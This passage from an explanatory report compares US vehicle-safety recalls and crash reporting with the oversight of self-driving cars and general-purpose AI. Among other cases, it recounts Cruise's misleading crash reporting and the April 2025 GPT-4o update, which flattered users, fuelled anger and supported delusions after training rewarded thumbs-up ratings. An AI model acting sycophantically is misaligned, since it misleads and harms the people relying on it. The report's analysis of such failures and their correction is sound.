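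Those problems are the reason for the proposed delay. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models did not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in low light. The agency also worries that more sensitive systems might brake for no reason and cause rear-end crashes. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because carmakers already had more than five years and 90 percent of new cars have some form of the technology. That figure is weak evidence that carmakers could meet the standard, because it includes systems that only slow the car a little.

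NHTSA estimates that the better brakes would save 360 lives a year. On that estimate, two more years of new vehicles without them would lead to about 720 more deaths over the time those vehicles are in use. The number would be smaller if many cars meet much of the standard before they have to, as cars did with stability control. It is much less clear how many crashes unnecessary braking would cause, and NHTSA has asked carmakers and the public for data on this.

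## What recalls fix and what they miss

New safety standards don't protect people in older cars, so carmakers correct defects in those cars through recalls. They recall tens of millions of vehicles a year, but nobody has reliably measured how many lives this saves.

### From complaint to repair

A recall usually goes through these stages:

1. Owners' complaints, early-warning reports, lawsuits or the maker's own tests suggest that something is wrong.
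2. The maker looks into it, and NHTSA may open its own investigation.
3. The maker decides whether its vehicles have a safety defect. If it says no, NHTSA can hear its arguments and then order a recall. If it still refuses, the government has to sue and prove the defect in court.
4. The maker reports the defect to NHTSA. NHTSA's *49 C.F.R. Part 573*, the regulation on these reports, allows five working days after the decision.
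5. The maker notifies the owners.
6. The maker repairs or replaces the vehicle for free, or refunds the price minus depreciation. In 2015 Congress extended the period for free remedies from 10 to 15 years.
7. The maker tells NHTSA every quarter how many vehicles it has repaired. NHTSA (2025) describes a statistical model that the agency uses to find high-risk recalls with unusually poor results.
8. NHTSA can fine a maker that reports late, hides information or neglects the repairs.

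The five-day limit is weak because the five days start only when the maker decides that a defect affects safety, and GM took years to decide that about its ignition switch. NHTSA therefore also investigates whether makers reported on time. Mashaw and Harfst report that carmakers paid more than $85 million in fines for late reporting between 2009 and 2014, and that fines for reporting and recall failures reached $470 million in 2015. That year Congress tripled the maximum fine to $105 million and let NHTSA pay rewards to whistleblowers.

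### Why recalls became easy to order

The bills that led to the 1966 Safety Act did not originally mention recalls. After hearing that carmakers kept quiet about defects or told owners only that their cars needed unspecified "improvements", Senator Walter Mondale proposed the requirement to notify owners, according to *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (Leventhal, 1975), a federal appeals court ruling. In 1971 GM warned 760,000 Corvair owners about a heater that could blow carbon monoxide into the car, but left them to pay for the repair. In 1974 Congress required carmakers to remedy defects for free, doubled the fines, and gave NHTSA the power to subpoena evidence.

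The Act circularly defined a defect as including "any defect" in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials, so judges had to decide what counted as one. The 1975 case concerned wheels that broke on GM pickup trucks from the early 1960s. GM blamed owners who had overloaded the trucks, often with campers. The government argued that a large number of failures was a defect, whatever the cause.

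Judge Leventhal's court rejected both positions and ruled that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal use, including misuse that the maker could reasonably have foreseen. Any number that is more than trivial counts as significant. If the part should last as long as the vehicle, the government does not have to show why it failed. The maker can still defend itself by proving that owners abused or neglected their vehicles in ways it could not have foreseen.

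Two years later the same court decided the Pitman Arms case, *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (D.C. Circuit, 1977), about a steering part that broke in Cadillacs. GM admitted the defect but said the part failed only in slow maneuvers such as parking, and so was not dangerous. The majority ruled for the government without requiring a trial on that point, because drivers lost control whenever the part broke.

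NHTSA could now treat repeated failures of a critical part as a safety defect even if nobody had been hurt. Many other systems for correcting products only allow action after someone has been hurt. Carmakers rarely challenged the agency in court after this change.

### Did recalls replace rules?

Mashaw and Harfst argue that American law made rules hard to adopt and recalls easy to order, so NHTSA moved from preventing dangers to correcting them. Before setting a new standard, the agency had to show that equipment few cars yet had would work, while for a recall it could point to parts that had already broken. Every president since Jimmy Carter has required some cost-benefit analysis of new rules, but no such requirement applies to recalls. Congress took away some of NHTSA's power over seat belts after the public revolt of 1974, but has repeatedly strengthened the agency's power over defects.

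Their early evidence was the number of vehicles recalled, which rose from about 15 million in 1966–70 to 33 million in 1971–75 and 39 million in 1976–80. Coglianese objected that these totals include recalls that carmakers began themselves and recalls that enforced existing standards. He argued that only defect recalls initiated by NHTSA should count as evidence that recalls had replaced rules. In his data, these did not increase in the late 1970s. They fell after the agency lost court cases over its rules in 1972, and rose only briefly after it won cases over recalls in 1975–77.

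NHTSA kept writing rules, according to Coglianese. Its car-safety regulations grew from 218 pages in 1976 to 572 in 2002. He suggested that new rules became less frequent because the agency had already covered most parts of the car, its budget had shrunk and the public had lost enthusiasm.

In their 2017 article, Mashaw and Harfst replied that the later rules were much less demanding. They also reported that recalls following a NHTSA investigation covered an average of 3.9 million vehicles a year from 1966 to 1985 and 8.2 million a year over the next thirty years. That is a 110 percent increase, while the average number of registered vehicles rose 64 percent.

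Their own data nevertheless support Coglianese on the timing. Judging by the share of recalls they attribute to NHTSA investigations, recalls prompted by investigations covered about 3 million vehicles in 1966–70, 20 million in 1971–75 and 22 million in 1976–80. Most of the early increase therefore came before the courts approved the lenient test for defects. Court decisions probably did not cause a sudden switch to recalls, but over several decades recalls became a much larger part of NHTSA's work.

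From 2011 to 2015, only 38 percent of recalls followed a NHTSA investigation. Mashaw and Harfst doubt that the other recalls were truly voluntary, because a manufacturer that hides a defect risks fines, lawsuits and scandal. If they are right, the recall system works partly because companies fear what NHTSA might discover.

### How many vehicles get repaired

Carmakers recalled about 147 million vehicles in 2011–15, more than in any earlier five-year period. They recalled nearly 100 million of these in 2014 and 2015, equivalent to two in five registered vehicles.

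Recall numbers have since fallen but are still large. NHTSA processed 1,073 recalls in 2024, covering more than 35 million vehicles and pieces of equipment. Digital Dealer, a trade publication, reports that the company Recall Masters counted 28 million recalled vehicles in 2025. Software defects accounted for 8.19 million of them, and makers can fix some of these defects by sending an update.

Mashaw and Harfst put the overall completion rate at 75 percent. At that rate, about 37 million of the vehicles recalled in 2011–15 would not have been repaired, although some will have been scrapped and others counted more than once. Canis gives a lower completion rate, 67 percent for 2010–14, while Recall Masters finds that rates eventually level off between 75 and 87 percent. NHTSA warns against comparing manufacturers' rates, because they depend on the age of the vehicles and whether replacement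 parts are available.

Many owners ignored recalls even when the repair was free. Tedlow and Hundt cite a completion rate of 75 percent for recalls the maker paid for from 1966 to 1974, but an average of 50 percent by 1980. They suggest that owners may have lost interest as recalls became more common. If so, recalling cars for minor faults could make owners less likely to respond to a recall for a dangerous one.

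### Do recalls prevent accidents?

In 1976 NHTSA's advisory council asked whether the safety benefits of recalls justified their cost, and answered, "Curiously, no one knows." Forty years later, Mashaw and Harfst found that little had changed. NHTSA evaluates individual safety features but has never done a similar study of whether recalls are worth their cost.

The costs of recalls are easier to estimate. NHTSA put the average direct cost at about $100 per vehicle. Mashaw and Harfst calculate that this comes to $2.1 billion a year for 2002–15, and to more than $4 billion with indirect costs such as damage to a company's share price. The government estimated that all of NHTSA's major rules cost about $5.5 billion a year.

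McDonald (2009), in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?*, complained that some recalls fix trivial faults. GM once recalled vans because a seat-belt chime stopped a fraction of a second short of the required time, although a warning light stayed on much longer. McDonald, who was also a lawyer for Volkswagen, estimated how many people die while driving to the dealer for recall repairs. He assumed 30 million trips of 20 miles each and arrived at 4.32 deaths a year, though his figures give 8.64. Either number is small enough that fixing a single serious defect could outweigh it.

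A stronger reason for doubt is that few crashes result from vehicle failure. The federal survey behind the 2.4 percent figure attributed 130 of 5,471 crashes to the condition of the vehicle, and some of those vehicles had worn out or lacked maintenance. The head of the carmakers' trade association told Congress that vehicle failures not due to poor maintenance caused less than 1 percent of accidents in 2014.

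These figures don't show that recalls are useless, because they count only crashes that happened after decades of recalls, and successful recalls would have reduced the share caused by defects. They also omit defects that make a crash deadlier without causing it, such as an airbag that fails to inflate.

The economists Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benitez-Silva provide the main evidence that recalls work. In *Do Vehicle Recalls Reduce the Number of Accidents?* (2011), they estimated that recalling a model reduces its accidents by an average of 10 percent, with estimates ranging from 8 to 19 percent. To estimate how the number of crashes changed with recalls, they sorted drivers into types and followed each type's average record over time, rather than following individual drivers. Economists call this a synthetic panel. For example, a researcher could compare drivers of the same age and sex in successive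 years, even if the data contained different people each year.

An early version of the study, which McDonald describes, put the reduction at 20 percent for repaired vehicles. Recalls with higher completion rates were also followed by fewer crashes over the next three years. Repairs that prevented accidents would explain this, but careful owners may be both more likely to answer a recall and less likely to crash.

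For repairs alone to reduce a model's accidents by 10 percent, the defect must have caused at least 10 percent of them, several times the share that defects cause among vehicles in general. This is possible for a badly defective model but surprising as an average, especially when so many recalled cars go unrepaired. The early version's estimate of a nearly 40 percent reduction for foreign cars with hazardous defects is even harder to believe. Some of the effect may come from dealers who notice worn brakes during the recall visit, or from owners who drive more carefully after a warning. Mashaw and Harfst also mention concern that the study accounted for too few other influences on accidents.

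Comparing recalled cars before and after repair also leaves out the defects that makers avoid because recalls are expensive. A recall of Firestone radial tires in the late 1970s cost $135 million, more than the company had earned in 1977, according to Tedlow and Hundt. Such losses give makers good reason to test their products more thoroughly, but nobody knows how many deaths that testing prevents.

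### Takata: fourteen years to a national recall

An airbag inflator burns a propellant to fill the bag with gas. The Japanese supplier Takata used ammonium nitrate, which moisture can damage over time. The damaged propellant burns too fast, and the pressure can burst the inflator's metal case and throw fragments at the car's occupants.

Honda received its first field report of the airbag problem in November 2001, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *NTSB to Release Long-Awaited Tire Safety Recommendations*, a set of 2015 articles that also covers Takata. Honda then repeatedly recalled cars for exploding driver's airbags. In the summer of 2010, Honda, Toyota and Nissan recalled about 100,000 vehicles, almost all outside the United States, because their passenger airbags could burst too. Takata had put too little propellant in some inflators, and vibration could break up the propellant.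 Honda and Toyota said their American cars had different inflators.

Honda, Toyota and Nissan did not recall large numbers of American cars for passenger airbags until 2013. Honda and Toyota then told NHTSA that they had discovered the problem in October 2011, and Nissan said it had done so in February 2013. Safety Research & Strategies doubts these dates because of the earlier recalls abroad. By 2013, the inflators were known to have killed three people.

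Takata continued to describe the problem as a manufacturing error in particular batches. In 2012, researchers at Pennsylvania State University published evidence pointing to the propellant itself, which burned much faster when pressure rose quickly. Takata had paid for the study and forbidden the researchers to name the company, and it waited two years to share the results with NHTSA, according to a New York Times report cited by Safety Research & Strategies.

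Takata also resisted a national recall. It wanted to replace inflators only in hot, humid states, although some had exploded elsewhere. In May 2015, more than thirteen years after Honda's first report, Takata admitted the defect and accepted national recalls in an agreement with NHTSA. By that October, the recalls covered 19 million vehicles from 12 carmakers, and NHTSA was preparing to coordinate the supply of replacement parts.

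Misunderstanding the cause could also make a repair ineffective. Honda replaced the inflator in Patricia Mincey's 2001 Civic during a 2009 recall. In June 2014 she had a moderate frontal crash and was left quadriplegic, which she blamed on an airbag that exploded with too much force. Four days later Honda recalled the car again. Takata's replacement inflators still contained ammonium nitrate, so installing one did not remove the danger in the design.

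NHTSA fined Takata $200 million in 2015, but the company had to pay only $70 million immediately and would owe the rest if it broke the agreement or had committed further violations. In January 2017 the Justice Department announced that Takata would plead guilty to wire fraud and pay $1 billion in criminal penalties. Carmakers eventually recalled more than 63 million Takata airbags. Canis reported in January 2021 that nearly 16 million of them had not been replaced. That was about a quarter, roughly the same share that goes unrepaired in an ordinary recall, even though this was the largest and best-known recall in American history.

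### When the whole industry shares a danger

Takata's propellant was a design choice, and recalls could eventually correct it because the other two global inflator makers used safer propellants. A recall can restore a product to its intended design or replace one company's bad design with a better one. It is much less useful when nearly every company's product has the same dangerous feature. Similarly, restoring an earlier version of an AI model is less useful if that version has the same weakness.

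NHTSA discovered this limit with GM's 1980 X-cars. Drivers complained that the rear wheels locked too early when they braked, which could make the car spin. The agency opened a formal investigation in July 1981. GAO (1983), Congress's auditing office, found that in the first 15 months of the investigation NHTSA delayed or skipped many of the steps its own guidelines called for. GM recalled some X-cars in 1981 and more in 1983, and the government then sued to make it recall them all.

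By 1985 NHTSA said it had more than 4,000 complaints, but its own publicity had made them hard to interpret. In January 1983 it had given television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, which an estimated 53 million people saw. The agency did not mention that the test was done on a slippery surface, or that the driver had been told not to ease off the brakes or steer out of the skid. Over the next two weeks, GM and NHTSA received more reports of skidding than in the previous three and a half years.

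The two sides tested 302 X-cars and 528 comparable cars. The tests showed no fault peculiar to the X-cars, whose brakes worked as well as competitors' brakes or better. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (Jackson, 1987), the trial judge ruled for GM mainly because of these results. The appeals court agreed in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (Starr, 1988). It reasoned that a broken wheel is evidence of a defect, but that any car can skid because of the road, the weather or the driver.

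American carmakers of the time designed many of their cars to lock the rear wheels first, which shortened the stopping distance but made the cars less stable. NHTSA's own brake standard encouraged this design, because it limited stopping distance without specifying which wheels should lock first. Mashaw and Harfst conclude that NHTSA had to write a rule if it wanted safer brakes across the industry.

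Judge Starr wrote that complaints alone might sometimes be enough to prove a defect and that NHTSA did not always need an engineering explanation. Tedlow and Hundt's conclusion that NHTSA cannot recall even the riskiest model as long as its parts don't break therefore goes further than the ruling. The tests also suggested that the X-car was not especially risky. But losing the case did make NHTSA more cautious. GAO later found that the agency had closed three other investigations because they resembled this one.

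In May 1985, shortly before the trial evidence closed, NHTSA proposed a new brake standard that would require the front wheels to lock before the rear wheels. It revised the proposal in January 1987 but had not issued the standard when the appeals court ruled in 1988.

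## Self-driving cars under the car-safety system

American law treats the software that drives a car as motor vehicle equipment, so NHTSA can seek a recall of it as it can for a wheel or an airbag. But no federal standard specifies how well such software must drive. Companies have put it on public roads under whatever permits a state required, and NHTSA has relied on crash reports and recalls to correct it. Automated driving therefore shows what happens when companies release AI into a system that already has ways to count crashes and order repairs.

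The software comes in two main kinds. Some systems do all the driving within certain areas and conditions, such as those in the taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Others, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time.

### The order to report crashes

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered makers and operators of both kinds of system to report their crashes. The version now in force, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent anyone to a hospital, set off an airbag, or hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. If the system does all the driving, the five-day deadline also applies to any crash after which a vehicle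 needed a tow, and the company must report most lesser crashes monthly. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million.

This deadline, unlike the five-day deadline for reporting a defect, starts when the company hears of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts.

NHTSA has adjusted the order several times. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes an amendment that gave companies five days to report some less serious crashes and redefined when a system counted as engaged. The 2025 version dropped a one-day deadline for reporting the worst crashes. It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, and it exempted many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary robotaxi. According to NHTSA's *Agency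 Information Collection Activities* (2026), the order now names 106 companies, and the agency expects reports of about 9,100 crashes a year. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

Companies don't have to report near misses or the number of miles their systems drive. NHTSA told critics that it uses the reports to spot possible defects, not to compare companies, and that it can demand mileage once it opens an investigation. The public therefore gets a count of crashes without the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at IIHS, the insurers' safety institute, studied driverless cars and their prototypes. They had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, and found that companies had blacked out part of nearly every crash description. They want NHTSA to require monthly mileage figures for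 each location.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Even perfect reporting could not quickly show whether automated cars kill fewer people, because deaths are so rare per mile. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out the consequences in *Driving to Safety* in 2016. The simplest case is a fleet that has never been in a fatal crash:

1. If the true death rate is *p* per mile, the chance of driving *N* miles without a death is about e^(−*pN*).
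2. With 95 percent confidence, one can rule out any rate that would make a deathless record less than 5 percent likely. The limit is where e^(−*pN*) = 0.05, so *pN* = ln 20, or almost exactly 3.
3. The highest rate still compatible with the record is therefore about 3/*N*.

A fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death (*N* = 3 ÷ 0.000000011) to show that its death rate is no worse than the American average of 1.10 per 100 million miles. RAND used a slightly lower death rate and got 275 million. It calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

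No company can do that much test driving before each release, so companies have to rely on other evidence, such as simulations and less serious crashes, or release the cars and wait. RAND's argument supports the view that some things can be learned only from use. It also means that a company won't know such a car's death rate until years after releasing it.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and at millions of miles a week it must have passed 273 million soon afterwards. But the 3/*N* rule applies only if nobody has died. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the crash still counts because the human statistics include blameless drivers too. One fatal crash raises the limit from 3/*N* to about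 4.7/*N*, and the distance needed from 273 million miles to about 431 million.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

Injuries are common enough to compare between Waymo and human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study from Waymo's research program, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from its reports to NHTSA and based the human benchmark on police-reported crashes and mileage in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. They weighted the benchmark toward the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most, and raised the human injury figures because drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police.

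eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the main results. Waymo had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 92 percent fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96 percent fewer at intersections.

Waymo has since applied the same method to its 271.3 million miles. The first column of figures below is calculated from the company's published reductions.

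| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Teoh and colleagues tested the claim independently in a study submitted to a journal. They read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same urban areas. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be between 60 and 75 percent. The judgments were subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo. It is hard to dismiss the large reduction as an artifact of the reporting rules, because two quite different methods found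 one.

Some of Waymo's advantage in injuries comes from empty cars, since nobody was in the Waymo in nearly half of the 64 crashes. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it and still make mistakes that an attentive person wouldn't. On the other hand, the benchmark averages all hours of the day. Waymo's *Do time of day and day of week matter* found that human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., so the comparison may be unfair to a taxi service that does much of its work at night.

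The evidence on deaths is much weaker. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This is twice the national death rate, partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each car. At that rate, human drivers would be in about one fatal crash over 50 million miles, so Waymo's record of none over that distance proves very little. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would be in about six. If Waymo had been in two, the difference would narrowly miss the usual test of statistical significance. Waymo doesn't analyze deaths separately and says it has too few miles to do so.

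These averages also combine many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, said that constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The results also apply only to Waymo, which volunteered its data. The public lacks similarly good evidence about other American operators because none publishes enough mileage for outsiders to calculate its crash rate.

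### Cruise: a fast remedy and a false report

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over towards the curb, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, three weeks after the crash, and Cruise soon stopped driverless service everywhere.

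In early November Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a similar collision. The fix came about five weeks after the first known case. A carmaker could hardly have designed a new part for a mechanical defect in that time. But nobody could check the fix in real use, because Cruise hadn't resumed driverless passenger rides when GM stopped funding the service in December 2024.

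Cruise's first reports to NHTSA had also left out the dragging. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty, and that November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. NHTSA's reporting order had required Cruise to report the crash, but only the video showed the dragging, which mattered most for the remedy.

### Tesla: two million cars and an uncertain repair

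Tesla's correction took far longer. In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, drove into a truck crossing the highway. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. Starting in 2018, Teslas using Autopilot or similar features hit parked emergency vehicles. NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021, after 11 such crashes.

The agency came to believe that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed, but in December 2023 it recalled about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States. That was 28 months after the investigation began and more than seven years after Brown's death. Tesla sent the software update over the air within days. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and temporarily suspended automatic steering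 for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

NHTSA did check the remedy in this case. It closed its investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused Autopilot in foreseeable ways. It immediately opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, and soon identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Its staff were also concerned that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and let them easily reverse it.

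The update might have prevented many crashes, so twenty crashes don't show that it failed. To judge whether it worked, NHTSA would need to know how many miles people drove with Autopilot on before and after the update. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further deaths in federal filings this November. The new cases involve either Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system. The published records are too heavily redacted to show whether the 2023 update worked.

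Software updates remove the slowest part of an ordinary recall, which is getting owners to bring in their cars, but they don't speed up the argument over whether there is a defect. In Tesla's case, that argument took almost all of the time.

### Waymo: fixes that did not hold

In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded Waymos doing the same thing about 20 times that fall.

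Waymo finished updating its fleet by mid-November, about eight weeks after the Atlanta video, and filed a formal recall of some 3,000 vehicles in December. Because the company runs its own taxis, it could update all of them without waiting for owners to respond. But Austin's school district reported five more violations in November, after Waymo had told it that new software would solve the problem. The district had its own cameras, so it could check the fix and found within weeks that it had failed.

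Waymo had a similar failure on freeways, where it began carrying passengers in California in November 2025. Its cars drove into construction zones, and in May 2026 it paused freeway rides nationwide while it made changes. It began gradually restoring them in late July. On November 5, three Waymos entered a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco, and in a separate incident another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. The DMV declared the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it on November 11, according to Sataua. Waymo again stopped freeway rides in every city.

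Waymo says its cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt in the recent freeway incidents, so NHTSA's order did not require the company to report them. The school bus violations were also near misses. Neither problem could have shown up in Waymo's excellent crash statistics, and the comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. California could act within a week because Waymo needed a state permit, and the DMV did not have to wait for a crash or prove a defect in court.

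### Was the country too cautious or too careless?

An R Street Institute essay by Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer uses driverless cars to warn against early alarm. In 2017 Congress considered two bills that would have set national rules for these cars and overridden some state rules. Safety groups, unions and trial lawyers objected, and both bills failed. Frazier and Thierer note that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, and argue that earlier use of driverless cars would have saved many of them.

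Driverless cars drove too few miles to have prevented more than a tiny fraction of those deaths. According to figures in Teoh and colleagues, Waymo drove 74,000 miles without a driver in 2020 and about 39 million in 2024. At the average American death rate, less than one person would die over 39 million miles. If Waymo had driven a hundred times as many miles in 2024 without a fatal crash, it would have prevented about 43 deaths that year. A federal law also probably couldn't have made the technology ready much sooner.

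The argument is stronger for the years ahead. If cars as safe as Waymo's could replace a large share of human driving, each year of delay would mean thousands more deaths. Waymo cites a second RAND study, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for nearly perfect ones. But bad crashes also cause delay. Teoh and colleagues blame just two crashes for the loss of public confidence and the end of whole programs. One was Cruise's, and in the other, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

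The sociologist Jack Stilgoe is more concerned with who gets to learn from a crash. In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, he studied the aftermath of Joshua Brown's death, which became public only when Tesla wrote about it almost two months later. He argues that companies treated such crashes as a way to improve their own algorithms and resisted new forms of oversight, which he calls a "privatization of learning". He contrasts this with aviation, where safety improved because the whole industry learned from accidents, and he wants companies to share their data.

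NHTSA's order later met part of this demand, and anyone can now download a list of crashes. But companies can still claim confidentiality for the description of a crash and the version of the software involved, the details a competitor would most need to avoid the same mistake. Cruise's conduct also supports Stilgoe's argument, since even regulators had trouble getting a full account from the company.

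Missy Cummings, an automation expert who became NHTSA's senior safety adviser in late 2021, doubts that regulators would understand full information about self-driving cars even if they got it. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she writes that federal and state transportation departments have too few people who know how the technology works. She cites a Cruise taxi that ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. The taxi's laser sensor had located the bus correctly, but the software rejected the reading and guessed where the rear should be from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. Investigators need considerable expertise to find a cause like that, or to judge whether a company has fixed it.

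One of Cummings's warnings has not held up well. She wrote that self-driving cars had about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions, but IIHS found that other drivers rear-ended Waymos less often than human-driven cars. Her complaint about expertise has become more pressing, because NHTSA has lost almost a third of its staff since 2024 while taking on harder work. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is developing rules for how automated cars behave on the road. According to a notice from the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA expects to test driving skills in ways that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". A competent driver will be much harder to describe than a crash-test dummy, and the agency once lost in court over its description of a dummy.

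## How AI failures are found, reported and corrected today

No agency like NHTSA oversees chatbots and other general-purpose AI. Developers mostly decide for themselves what counts as a failure, what caused it and whether they have fixed it. They can withdraw a faulty model within days, far faster than a carmaker can repair its cars. But some of the most serious known failures went unnoticed for months, and outsiders can rarely check whether a fix worked.

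### How developers notice failures

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers monitor released models in layers. Automated filters check users' requests and the model's answers in real time. Slower, more thorough programs examine whatever the filters flag, and other programs periodically search stored logs for problems that the filters miss.

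This monitoring does catch some people who misuse AI. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes hacking, scams, surveillance and influence campaigns that the company's staff disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It can't show how much misuse they missed, because it covers only what they caught.

Automated monitors are worse at detecting failures in generative-AI services than in other cloud services. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined hundreds of thousands of incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers or customers, not monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in other cloud services. The monitors for AI services also raised more false alarms, 11.0 percent against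 3.8 percent, and engineers took about 70 percent longer to bring the incidents under control.

Most of these incidents were slow responses, outages and failed installations, not harm to people. Among the severe cases that the researchers studied closely, 14.5 percent involved invalid output from the model, which users often had to report. A monitor that counts failed requests will not detect a fluent but wrong answer. Part of the gap may close as the services mature, because nearly half were still in development or preview.

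Outsiders find far more of the AI failures that become public than companies do. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. The study removed scams, misinformation and other cases that didn't fit its question, leaving 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. Internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5 percent. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the rest. The true share detected internally is probably higher, because failures that a company quietly finds and fixes seldom reach the database.

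In 57.5 percent of the 480 cases, somebody recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually in response to outside pressure. Mumtaz and colleagues also found that 87.5 percent of the internally detected cases showed at least some of the monitoring that the European Union's AI Act requires, compared with 5.3 percent of the others. That comparison is partly circular, because the researchers counted how a failure was detected as one sign of monitoring. They also relied on keywords in the reports and did not try to establish whether anyone had broken the law.

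### The flattering ChatGPT update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported delusions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The company responded with a rollback, meaning that it withdrew the update and restored an earlier version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

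1. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday.
2. By Sunday, users' feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear.
3. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, which reduced the flattery.
4. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

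The episode with OpenAI's update lasted about five days, while many recalled cars are still unrepaired years later. But a fault in an AI model can spread as fast as a fix. OpenAI's update reached millions of users in two days, whereas a defect in a new car part takes years to reach millions of drivers because carmakers usually introduce the part in a few models.

In an early diagnosis, OpenAI attributed the problem to the combined effect of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial in tests. One change rewarded the model in training for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

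Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the company's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update because of these results and later called this the wrong decision. This is awkward for anyone who relies on releasing AI in steps, because OpenAI did try the update on real users first, but it measured whether they liked the model, and people tend to like flattery.

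OpenAI alone decided to release the update and to withdraw it. Any user could see the flattery and test whether the restored version was better. Only OpenAI had the records that might show how many people the update had harmed, and its account of the incident gives no estimate. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior, including deception, block a release even when the measurements looked good.

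### Failures caught before public release

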